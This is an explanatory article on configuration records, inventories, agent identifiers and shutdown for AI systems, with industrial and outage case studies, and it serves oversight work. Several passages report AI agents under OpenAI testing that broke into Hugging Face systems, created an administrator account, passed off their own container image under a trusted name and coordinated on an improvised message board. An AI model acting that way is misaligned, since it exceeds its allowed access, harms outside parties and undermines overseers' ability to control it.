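# Configuration Management and Shutdown Capability in the Control of AI Systems

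## What are configuration management and shutdown capability?

Configuration management means recording what a system consists of, controlling changes to it and checking that what runs matches the record. Shutdown capability is the tested technical and organisational ability to halt a system or a chosen part of it. Engineers developed both for physical equipment, such as missiles and factory machines, well before anyone had to consider shutting down an AI system.

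Configuration management and shutdown capability belong together because people cannot halt a program they do not know is running. This is a practical difficulty with AI because one trained model can run as many copies on many machines, and some of those copies can start others. Human oversight here means that people can notice, understand and correct what a system does. Configuration records help them notice and understand it, and shutdown is the bluntest way to correct it.

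### The four activities

The guidelines from ISO (2017), the international standards body, give the usual division of configuration management: identification, change control, status accounting and audit, preceded by planning. A hypothetical travel agency that runs an AI booking assistant can illustrate these steps.

Identification means choosing which parts to track and writing down their approved state. In *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011), a manual for the US standards body NIST, Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues call each tracked part a configuration item and the approved state a baseline. A baseline is a set of specifications that people have "formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time" and may change only through an established procedure. For the agency, the baseline might include the model's version, the text of its instructions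 and a rule that it may refund up to €200 without asking anyone.

Change control is that set procedure. Suppose a manager wants to raise the refund limit to €500. In ISO's sequence, someone documents the need for the change, someone evaluates it, and someone with authority accepts or rejects it. If it is accepted, the engineers carry it out and verify it. Larger organisations give the decision to a configuration control board, a standing group of qualified people.

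Status accounting records the current configuration, the changes people have proposed, and how far each approved change has progressed. An entry might read "new limit live on nine of twelve servers". An audit then compares the record with the actual system. If the auditor finds a server that still has last month's instructions, the system has undergone configuration drift, which means that what is running has come to differ from the baseline.

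Johnson and colleagues use continuous monitoring where ISO uses an audit, which seems to suit software better. They say a typical system changes constantly, and an audit of a system that changes daily is out of date within a day. Their definition of a configuration item also suits AI better. ISO defines it as an entity that "satisfies an end use function", which describes a missile's guidance unit well but a password poorly. Johnson and colleagues require only that the part be identifiable and that people control it separately. This definition includes passwords, as it should, because a new password can change what an AI system is able to do as much as a new model can.

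### Origins in missiles and spacecraft

Configuration management came out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s. According to the textbook *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications*, people on the launch programme found that they had poor records of the changes made to prototypes already in orbit, including part numbers. Nobody could inspect the hardware any more, so any information missing from the records was lost.

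A change to one part could also require changes to others. If an engineer raised a subsystem's voltage from 5 to 7 volts, every component on that supply had to change too, and somebody had to tell the people responsible for each one. Around 1960, the managers of the Minuteman missile made this technical log a management tool by adding a rule that they would reject any proposed change submitted without an estimate of its cost and its effect on the schedule.

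The US Air Force issued a regulation on configuration management in 1962 and a detailed manual in June 1964. According to the launch-site history *Moonport*, NASA's Apollo manual of May 1964 followed the Air Force's procedures. The Air Force's definition at the time covered identification, control and accounting. The manual dealt with inspections in a separate exhibit, and later standards added audit as the fourth activity.

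The problem of how finely to divide a system carries over from those years to AI almost unchanged. In *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect*, a review of how the manual had worked in practice, Bashaw and Gardella (1967) describe a programme that tracked its equipment down to the single "black box". This produced 115 separate items, each with its own specification to review and correct, and the small project office struggled with the paperwork. The remedy was to group boxes into a "design package" and treat the package as one item. Bashaw and Gardella also warn that with too few items, each review becomes unwieldy.

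### What an AI system consists of

Keeping track of an AI system or stopping it involves more components than the model, though people often speak of the system as if it were the model alone.

| Part | What it is | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training | Version and a digital fingerprint of the file |
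| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's words | Full text and date of approval |
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and permissions | Code version and settings |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a payment service | Which ones, and with what limits |
| Credentials | Passwords and digital keys that open other systems | Issuer, holder, what each one opens, expiry date |
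| Containers | Packages that keep a program and its files apart from others on the same machine | Version and host machine |
| Cluster | A group of linked computers that share out jobs | Which job runs on which machine |
| Accelerator chips | Processors that do the model's arithmetic | Serial number, location, owner |

A change in any row can alter what the system does, even when the checkpoint stays the same. For example, a booking assistant that can read a calendar poses little risk, but the same checkpoint can empty an account if it is given a payment credential.

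The rows also tend to have different owners. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) stresses that control over such systems is spread among many actors. The travel agency writes its own system prompt, but an AI developer may control the checkpoint, a cloud company the cluster, and a payment firm the refund service. Even if each keeps an accurate record of its own part, there may be no record of the whole.

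The terms model, agent, sub-agent and instance are easy to mix up. The model is the trained network, which is stored on disk as a checkpoint and does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. The agent is the model together with the harness, tools and credentials that let it act. The travel agency's booking agent, for example, can search for flights, take payments and issue refunds. A sub-agent is another agent that the first one starts for one piece of the job, so the booking agent may hand the hotel search to a sub-agent. An instance is one running copy. If forty customers are writing at once and each has a separate copy, forty instances of the booking agent are running, plus any sub-agents they have started.

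This matters when someone wants to stop the assistant. Deleting the checkpoint from the disk doesn't stop the forty running copies, because the weights are already in the chips' memory. Killing all forty copies leaves the checkpoint on the disk, so someone could use it to start the assistant again.

### Stopping everything, or only a part

In industry, the means of stopping a process are separate from the process itself. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) gives the examples of emergency buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor, and describes the ability to halt a process as a property of its surroundings. By that standard, a line in the system prompt that tells an agent to stop on request is not a shutdown capability, because it works only if the agent complies. Testing, which the definition requires, matters because nobody knows whether a stop procedure works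 until someone has tried it under realistic conditions.

A full stop ends every instance. Often an operator wants something narrower:

- Throttling reduces the system's computing power, access or request rate without stopping it. The agency might let its agent handle one refund a minute, which limits the damage while people investigate.
- Disabling one capability removes a single tool or permission. The agent goes on answering questions about flights and can no longer pay anyone.
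- Rolling back replaces the current version with an earlier one. The service continues, on last week's system prompt or an older checkpoint.

Each of these depends on configuration records. A rollback needs a known good baseline to return to, and it restores only the configuration, so it does not reverse refunds that the agent has already paid. Disabling a capability works only if the operator can separate it from the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

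### The emergency stop and the safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm, including harm from the halt itself, since stopping a machine can injure someone. The industrial emergency stop illustrates what is needed to reach a safe state.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to start the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other operation, but it must not disable other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Some equipment may therefore have to stay on. For example, if a magnetic chuck lost power while the metal workpiece it holds was still spinning, the piece could fly off. Each stop device also has a defined span of control, the section of machinery it governs, so a worker who presses a button should know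 which machines it will affect.

Engineers classify machine stops by what happens to the power. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, explains that a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled standstill and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, and it does not count as an emergency stop.

Software has loose equivalents of these categories. Killing the booking agent's process is like a category 0 stop. It is quick, but it can leave a customer who has paid for a flight that was never booked. Letting the agent finish or cancel the open transaction before ending the process is like a category 1 stop. This avoids leaving the transaction half-finished, but gives a misbehaving agent a few more seconds to act. Which is safer depends on what the agent is doing at the time. European law requires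 certain AI systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that the law does not specify what such a state is.

The ISO machinery standard requires an emergency stop to be designed so that the person pressing it need not consider the consequences, because the designers have already done so. This requirement will be hard to carry over to AI systems. An operator whose AI agents handle other firms' payments or a hospital's appointments usually has no such assurance, and will hesitate. The standard also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never as a replacement for them.

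### From knowing what runs to restarting it

Stopping an AI system takes six steps, of which pressing the button is the fourth.

1. Know what runs. The operator keeps an inventory, a list of all configuration items and running instances with their owners and locations.
2. Detect a problem. A monitor raises an alert, a customer complains, or another company's security staff call. The baseline helps here, because it tells people what normal looks like.
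3. Decide. Someone with stop authority, the right to order a halt, judges that the evidence is good enough and chooses between a full stop and a narrower measure.
4. Stop. The command has to reach every instance concerned and bring it to a safe state.
5. Verify the stop. People check that the activity has really ended, preferably with evidence from outside the system, such as the payment firm's own log.
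6. Restart. After the repair, someone approves a baseline and starts the system on purpose. In the machinery standard, releasing the emergency button must not set the machine going again, and the same rule makes sense for software.

A failure at one step can waste good work at the others. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. The escalator had a marked stop button beside it, but according to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The equipment for step four was in place, but nobody took step three. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face had the opposite gap. It detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing that the source was AI agents OpenAI was testing.

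Suppose the travel agency's failure is in step one. Its inventory lists twelve instances of the booking agent. A week ago, an engineer started a thirteenth on a test machine to investigate a fault, gave it the same payment credential and forgot about it. On Friday night, a flaw in the shared software makes the agents refund the same bookings repeatedly. The manager on duty orders a full stop, all twelve listed instances end within a minute, and the control screen shows none running. The thirteenth, missing from the inventory, keeps paying refunds until Monday, when the payment firm calls to ask why.

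The stop command worked every time anyone used it, but nobody sent it to the test machine, so a faster or more forceful command would not have helped. An inventory based on what the machines were running, rather than on what staff had registered, would have shown the extra copy. Cancelling the shared payment credential would also have stopped the refunds from every copy, but the thirteenth copy would have kept running with all its other tools.

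## How can an operator know which AI systems are running, and in what configuration?

The travel agency's thirteenth booking agent kept running because nobody could turn the order "stop the booking agent" into a complete list of machines. Making such a list requires a series of records, starting with a file of weights and ending with each running agent, the credentials it holds and the sub-agents it has started. If one record is missing, the operator cannot trace anything after it.

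### From a checkpoint to a running agent

The first record is a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, the file's "digital fingerprint". A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An engineer who finds an unlabelled file on a server can therefore compute its hash and look it up. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), a proposal for secure research facilities, identifies models this way and also hashes their outputs, such as tables and plots.

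A hash is a safer identifier than a name, because anyone can put a new file under an old name. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI describes how agents under test put their own container image into an internal store under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. Comparing hashes would have exposed the image, which a search by name would have returned as genuine.

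An operator can conclude less from a hash that doesn't match than from one that does. If an engineer converts a checkpoint to another file format, or stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory, the hash changes completely even though the model may behave almost as before. The operator therefore has to hash each converted version and record which checkpoint it came from.

The system prompt is text and the harness is mostly code, so engineers can version and hash both in the same way. They also need to record settings such as the permitted tools and how long the model may reason before it answers. A deployment record then lists which checkpoint is running with which prompt, harness and settings, on which machines, since what date, and who approved it. Without this record, the operator knows which parts were approved but not which combination customers are using.

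One deployment can have many instances, and each needs an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier with two parts, a system identifier shared by all instances and an instance identifier unique to each. An operator could then address a stop command to the whole system or to a single instance.

Their "instance" is roughly one chat session, with its own user and history, which can cause confusion because one copy of the weights in a server's memory may serve many sessions at once. Ending one session leaves the copy running, while stopping the copy ends all of its sessions, including harmless ones. The records therefore have to show which sessions each running copy is serving.

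If each agent instance has its own credential, the operator can cancel one instance's access without affecting the others, and the payment firm's log records which instance acted. Sharing a credential loses both advantages. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for an internal software store until responders removed that credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July 2026.

Standards for issuing separate credentials already exist. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates. They include SPIFFE, a framework that gives each workload a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across many systems.

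The last record is of which agent started which sub-agent, and it is the hardest to keep. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that stopping an agent may also require stopping its sub-agents, and that there are no methods for determining when an agent has created one. The harness can log the sub-agents it starts. But an agent might also call a model at another company, or train or program a new agent itself. In those cases the operator may see only an outgoing request or one more job on the cluster.

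### Identifiers that outsiders can read

The records described so far are for the operator's own staff. But the first people to notice a misbehaving agent often work elsewhere, and they need a way to tell the operator which agent it is.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that gathers shopping and media recommendations from many websites. It malfunctions, flooding discussion forums and overloading other services. Each service can block the agent's access token or internet address, but the agent carries on elsewhere, and nobody can tell that the complaints concern a single agent. If the agent presents the same ID to every service, the company running it receives several reports about that ID, investigates and can shut the agent down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such IDs to the process numbers that let an operating system monitor or restrict one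 program.

The operator also has to be able to trace an ID reported by an outsider to something it can stop. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning within one organisation's systems, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. With a table that maps global identifiers to local ones, the payment firm could report a global ID on Friday night and the travel agency could find the agent it belongs to.

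IDs can also link agents to each other. In another scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. This works only if every company in the chain issues IDs. A model running on a private computer may have none, and anyone can break the link by manually copying an old conversation into a new session.

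An attacker could also forge an ID by altering it in transit, inventing one in another company's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a technical link between the ID and each output the agent sends. Even a genuine ID can carry outdated information. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes the system and its tests.

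How much information to attach is disputed, because a record of what a personal assistant does can reveal a lot about its user's life. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose an "agent card" that could list an agent's tools, permissions, goals and the people responsible for it. They argue that riskier activities should require more detail. That seems reasonable for a company's booking agent, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant whose tasks may range from writing a birthday card to moving money.

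### Declaration, discovery and the gap between them

GOVERN 1.6 in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, calls on organisations to have mechanisms for inventorying their AI systems and to fund those mechanisms according to the organisation's risk priorities. It doesn't specify what an inventory should record. For that, an operator can use an older NIST document, SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems. Its inventory control, CM-8, calls for information including the system's name, the software's owner and version, and the machine's name and network address, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8*.

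Operators can collect these entries in two ways. In a declared inventory, owners register the systems they run. They know each system's purpose and who approved it, which a scanner usually can't detect. But owners forget to register systems, or assume that a quick test doesn't count, and they rarely delete the entries for tests that have ended.

Software builds a discovered inventory by looking for what is there. It can list the programs on each machine, the jobs on a cluster and the chips in use, search disks for files with a known hash, and watch for traffic to AI companies. This finds the forgotten test, but only where the software looks. *CM-8 System Component Inventory* reproduces NIST's guidance, which gives the example of virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical one. They don't show up on the network when they are not in use, so NIST accepts an inventory that is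 as complete "as is deemed reasonable". An extension of the control covers automatic detection of unauthorised components.

Comparing the two lists is more informative than either list alone. Suppose the developer that supplies the travel agency's model has 50 instances on its register. A scan finds 40, of which 36 are on the register, so somebody has to find the owners of the other four. The scan did not find the remaining 14 registered instances. Staff investigate and learn that five have ended and nine are running on machines the scanner can't reach. The developer now knows of 49 running instances, 45 registered and four not.

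The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many instances both lists missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Of the 40 instances in the scan, 36, or 90%, were on the register. If the scan is a fair sample, the register covers about 90% of everything running:

estimated total = 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50

So about one instance is probably still missing. This estimate is likely to be too low, because it assumes a fair sample, and a machine that nobody registered is often one that nobody thought to scan either.

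If no company controls an agent, others have to find it. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could detect very large deployments by their use of computing power. This method would not detect a few agents running on someone's own hardware.

### Detecting drift

An inventory shows that an instance exists, but someone has to compare the instance with its baseline to find out whether it is still in its approved configuration. Three more controls from SP 800-53 provide what this comparison needs. CM-2 covers the baseline, CM-3 covers change control and CM-6 covers configuration settings. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, from the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, lists them among all 56 controls and enhancements in this family. CM-6, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM*, includes documenting and approving any deviation from the established settings.

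To check the booking agent for drift, software would compute the hashes of the checkpoint, prompt and harness on each server, read the current settings, and compare all of them with the baseline from CM-2. For each difference, it would look for an approved change under CM-3 or an approved deviation under CM-6. Suppose the refund limit is €500 but the baseline lists €200. If a manager approved the increase, the baseline is out of date. If nobody approved it, the server has drifted.

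Hashes alone aren't enough for this check, because they show only that two files differ. A corrected comma in the system prompt and a deleted refund rule both produce a mismatch. Someone has to compare the texts, and the settings one by one, to see whether the difference matters.

Checking the files on a server may not show what an agent is running. If engineers update the prompt file without restarting the agent, the file matches the new baseline, but the agent may still be using the old text. The harness should therefore record a hash of what it loads at startup. If an intruder controls the server, the server's own report can't be trusted, so the comparison with the baseline should include evidence from outside the server, such as network logs.

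A drift check might have caught unauthorised changes in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI, agents created an administrator account on the internal software store on 26 June 2026 and installed plug-ins over the following days. The store failed late on 4 July. Responders found the account, the plug-ins and several unauthorised repositories during the recovery on 5 July. A daily comparison of the store's administrator accounts with an approved list would probably have shown the new account by 27 June. Some software also automatically reverses differences from the approved configuration, but this has its own risks.

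### Bills of materials for AI

The travel agency can't hash a checkpoint it never holds, so it depends on its suppliers' records for the parts it buys. In ordinary software, these records are software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) finds that existing standards don't fully cover AI systems, because models and datasets raise further questions, such as where they came from.

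In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, to supplement those for ordinary software. The elements fall into seven clusters: the document's own metadata, system properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the supplier lists the name, version, producer, hash and hash algorithm, as well as the model it was built from and any known derivatives.

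The hash is probably the most useful of these entries for a stop order. If the developer withdraws a checkpoint, every customer that holds a copy can search its own machines for the hash without further help. The lineage entry is less useful. It is part of a general description that also covers the model's intended uses and limitations, and it can list only the derivatives that the supplier knows about. The supplier may not know about all of them, because a customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model does not need to tell anyone.

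A bill of materials, which the working group describes as a list of ingredients, also covers the parts used to build a system. An operator can't use it to find out how many copies are running or who started them.

### An order to stop every copy of one model

Suppose the developer finds a serious fault in its checkpoint and orders its staff to stop every copy. Of the 49 instances it knows about, 38 run the original checkpoint. The other 11 run a derivative that another team fine-tuned (trained further) for hotel bookings. A fiftieth instance, which the developer doesn't know about, runs the original checkpoint in a researcher's workspace.

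The staff search the known machines for the checkpoint's hash, find 38 instances and stop them all. Their screen shows 38 of 38 stopped, but there were 50 instances, so they stopped 76%.

| Search | Instances found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash, known machines only | 38 of 50 | 76% |
| Exact hash, workspaces included | 39 of 50 | 78% |
| Hash plus lineage, known machines only | 49 of 50 | 98% |
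| Hash plus lineage, workspaces included | 50 of 50 | 100% |

The hash search missed the derivative and the workspace copy for different reasons. The staff searched the machines that held the derivative, but fine-tuning had changed its weights and therefore its hash, so only a lineage record could connect it to the original model. Chan and colleagues recommend giving a fine-tuned system a new identifier, because it may behave differently, and linking that identifier to the old one. The researcher's workspace copy still had the original hash, so a wider scan would have found it, but better lineage records would not have helped.

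The example assumes there are 50 instances, but a real operator can only estimate the total. A coverage percentage that uses the operator's own register as the total will be too high.

Someone also has to decide whether a derivative counts as a copy. A fine-tuned version may well have inherited a fault in the original weights, but if the fault is in one team's system prompt, stopping other teams' agents achieves nothing. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI included derivatives when it stopped training and inference for those based on the research model behind most of the intrusion. Four days later, it found another checkpoint from the same family running.

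### What organisations had adopted by October 2026

Adoption is patchy, as far as outsiders can see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Seven published stable identifying details that a website could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary traffic from a Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their origin. The signature confirms the product, whereas the ID that Chan and colleagues have in mind would identify the individual instance.

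In the same index, 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but on some business platforms users could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and didn't test the products, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so internal inventories may be better than the published record suggests.

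Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last for one task or permanently, and how to revoke an agent's keys. Their proposed project covers agents inside organisations but not those arriving from untrusted sources. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses. He is due to present NIST's next steps in November.

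The G7 elements are voluntary too. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that they could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act, which may be the stronger incentive. In August 2026 OpenAI was still developing a company-wide tool to find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. Such a tool depends on every workload carrying those labels.

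### Why the harness belongs in the record

The best evidence against tracking checkpoints alone, though that would be much simpler, comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face intrusion. It measures how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its assignment while it works on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI found that this propensity could fall by a factor of more than 100 under the ChatGPT harness and system prompt that its customers use. It also reports that under the harness and prompt of Codex, its coding product, the propensity was less than 1% of the baseline, which was measured with a lighter, generic kind of prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

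For example, a model that went out of bounds in 200 of 1,000 runs with the research prompt would do so in about two with the production setup. These counts are invented because OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates. Caution is also warranted because OpenAI tested its own products and calls the Codex experiments preliminary, and because "can drop" may describe the most favourable case. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

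Even if the true effect were only tenfold, an inventory entry that named only the checkpoint would cover two systems with very different risks. A safety test therefore applies to the whole combination the testers ran. If the travel agency moves its agent to a new harness, the checkpoint's hash stays the same, but the old test result may no longer hold.

A complete record of the configuration doesn't predict behaviour. During the ExploitGym runs, agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and OpenAI found that an agent's chance of taking part could rise with the amount of reasoning it was allowed and the difficulty of its task. An operator can record the reasoning allowance, which is a setting, but task difficulty is harder to record in advance. The 198 tasks (22% of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The notes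 were not part of any baseline either, so two instances with identical records could behave differently if one had come across a message from another agent.

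## What goes wrong when configuration is automated?

An operator can correct a server by hand when it drifts from its baseline, but on a large cluster nobody has time to do this for every program. Many operators therefore use desired-state automation, software that keeps comparing a system with a declared target and changes the system to match. This software repairs many faults before anyone notices them, but it can also undo a manual shutdown or put one bad setting on every machine within seconds.

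### The control loop

Automated configuration software repeatedly observes the system, compares it with the target and acts on any difference. Kubernetes is a widely used program for running software on clusters, and the *Controllers* page of its manual illustrates this process with a thermostat. Someone sets the temperature they want (the desired state). The thermostat measures the actual temperature (the current state) and switches the heating on or off to bring the two closer.

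Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each of which holds one or more containers. Suppose the travel agency puts each copy of its booking agent in its own pod and sets a target of ten. The loop then works roughly like this:

```
target = 10
repeat forever:
    running = count_copies()               # observe
    difference = target - running          # compare
    if difference > 0: start(difference)   # act
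    if difference < 0: stop(-difference)
    wait a moment
```

Kubernetes divides this work among many small loops called controllers, which mostly send requests to a central server for other components to carry out. Its designers accept that a busy cluster may never reach a stable state, as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

The ambition behind such software goes back at least to IBM's autonomic computing programme of 2001. IBM took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort, and argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess proposed systems that would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves, while administrators only set the goals. Kephart and Chess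 also foresaw that people would sometimes set the wrong goals, and that systems would need protection against dangerous ones. The loop above has no such protection, so if someone types 100 instead of 10, it starts ninety more copies.

### Stopping copies that the loop replaces

Suppose one copy of the booking agent starts paying false refunds and the manager on duty kills it. On its next pass, the loop counts nine copies and starts a tenth. If the manager kills all ten, the loop starts ten more. A ReplicaSet, the Kubernetes object that maintains a fixed number of copies, is designed to replace pods that are "deleted or terminated for any reason", according to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*. It therefore replaces a copy that someone stopped deliberately just as it would replace one that crashed.

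The replacement comes from the same template as the old copy, so it will have any fault that was in the checkpoint or the system prompt. If the old copy went wrong because of something it had read, the new one may behave normally, and staff may never learn the cause.

The manager therefore has to set the target to zero first, and the loop then stops all ten copies by itself. If the manager kills the copies first, the loop can start replacements before the target changes, each with a working payment credential.

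Stopping one particular copy is harder. If the manager lowers the target from ten to nine, Kubernetes chooses which copy to remove, and it tends to remove newer copies before older ones. The manager can mark a pod as preferred for deletion, but Kubernetes doesn't guarantee the order. The manager can also change the pod's label so that it no longer belongs to the set, as engineers do when they want to examine a faulty copy. The loop then starts a replacement, and the faulty copy keeps running outside the set. If the manager later sets the target to zero, the ten copies in the set stop, but the relabelled copy keeps running.

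Another control loop may also set the target. Kubernetes' autoscaler adjusts the number of copies to match the workload, by default every 15 seconds (Kubernetes, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*). Kubernetes (2026) announced in September that the autoscaler can now reduce a program to zero copies when it has no work and start it again when, for example, a queue of requests grows. If a screen shows zero copies, someone may have stopped the booking agent, or there may just be no customers waiting, in which case the next customer could start it again.

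Many operators also keep the declared state in Git, a system that stores successive versions of files. Argo CD is a tool that makes a cluster match those files. By default, it doesn't react to manual changes on the live cluster, but *Automated Sync Policy* describes an optional self-healing mode that reverses them. With this mode on, if a manager sets the target to zero on the cluster, ten copies may soon be running again. Deleting everything from the files may not work either, because when Argo CD removes obsolete parts automatically, by default it won't leave an application with nothing, to protect against human error.

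In a product from GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, automation restored components that staff had scaled down for backups. GitLab's fix, *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero*, makes the automation leave a component off when someone has manually set its number of running copies to zero. This seems a sensible rule for AI agents too, although a component that someone has set to zero by mistake will also stay off.

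To stop a system reliably, staff therefore have to start at the highest layer that sets the target, often the files in Git, and work down. They also have to count the running copies afterwards, because a pod can keep running for a long time after its target has changed.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

People who configure machines by hand also make mistakes. On 1 August 2012, the order router of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. The US securities regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

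The old code, known as Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until they added up to the full amount. In 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move, and left it on the servers. In July 2012 the company prepared new code that reused Power Peg's old activation flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

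Knight had warnings that morning. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

Seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. While the router was still live, staff tried to fix it by restoring an older version of the code on the seven working servers, without establishing that this version was safe for the orders now coming in. Those orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began running Power Peg as well.

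The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short, and lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay another $12 million in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on market access.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but this limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. If the positions had built up evenly to their final $6.65 billion, they would have passed the limit in the first second. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

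Desired-state automation would probably have prevented this failure, because a loop that compared all eight servers with the target state would have found and replaced the old code. Knight introduced the new code a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the trading programme that needed it started only on 1 August, so the early stages of the rollout did not test it with live orders.

### The same bad file on every machine

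In the outages of 2024 and 2025, automation gave every machine the same bad configuration. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to its software on Windows computers around the world. The file relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing value from memory it was not allowed to access, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million machines.

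CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so they couldn't download the correction and people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike had released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent files of this type to all customers at once. After the outage, it began releasing these files in stages too.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had the same gap. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file that its bot detector uses. The software that read the file failed when there were more than 200 entries. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how an automated process regenerated the file every five minutes and quickly sent it to the whole network.

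At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

The engineers ended the outage by stopping the generator from producing new files, inserting an old file that worked, and restarting the software that handled traffic. If they had left the generator running, it could have sent out another bad file within five minutes. As with a ReplicaSet, they had to deal with the source of the configuration before they could correct the machines.

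### The switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, began when staff disabled an internal testing tool. They were gradually introducing a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and the tool didn't support the new size. They chose to disable it because it had no effect on customers. To do so, they used Cloudflare's kill switch for rules, which sent the change to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

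Staff had used this switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but they had never applied it to a rule of the "execute" type, which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code looked for the results of the second set, found none and failed. The error had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

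So the kill switch did disable its target, but the rest of the system couldn't function without it. The travel agency could have the same problem if it disabled the booking agent's payment tool and the harness crashed while waiting for a reply. An operator therefore has to test a switch on each type of component it is supposed to disable and watch the software around that component.

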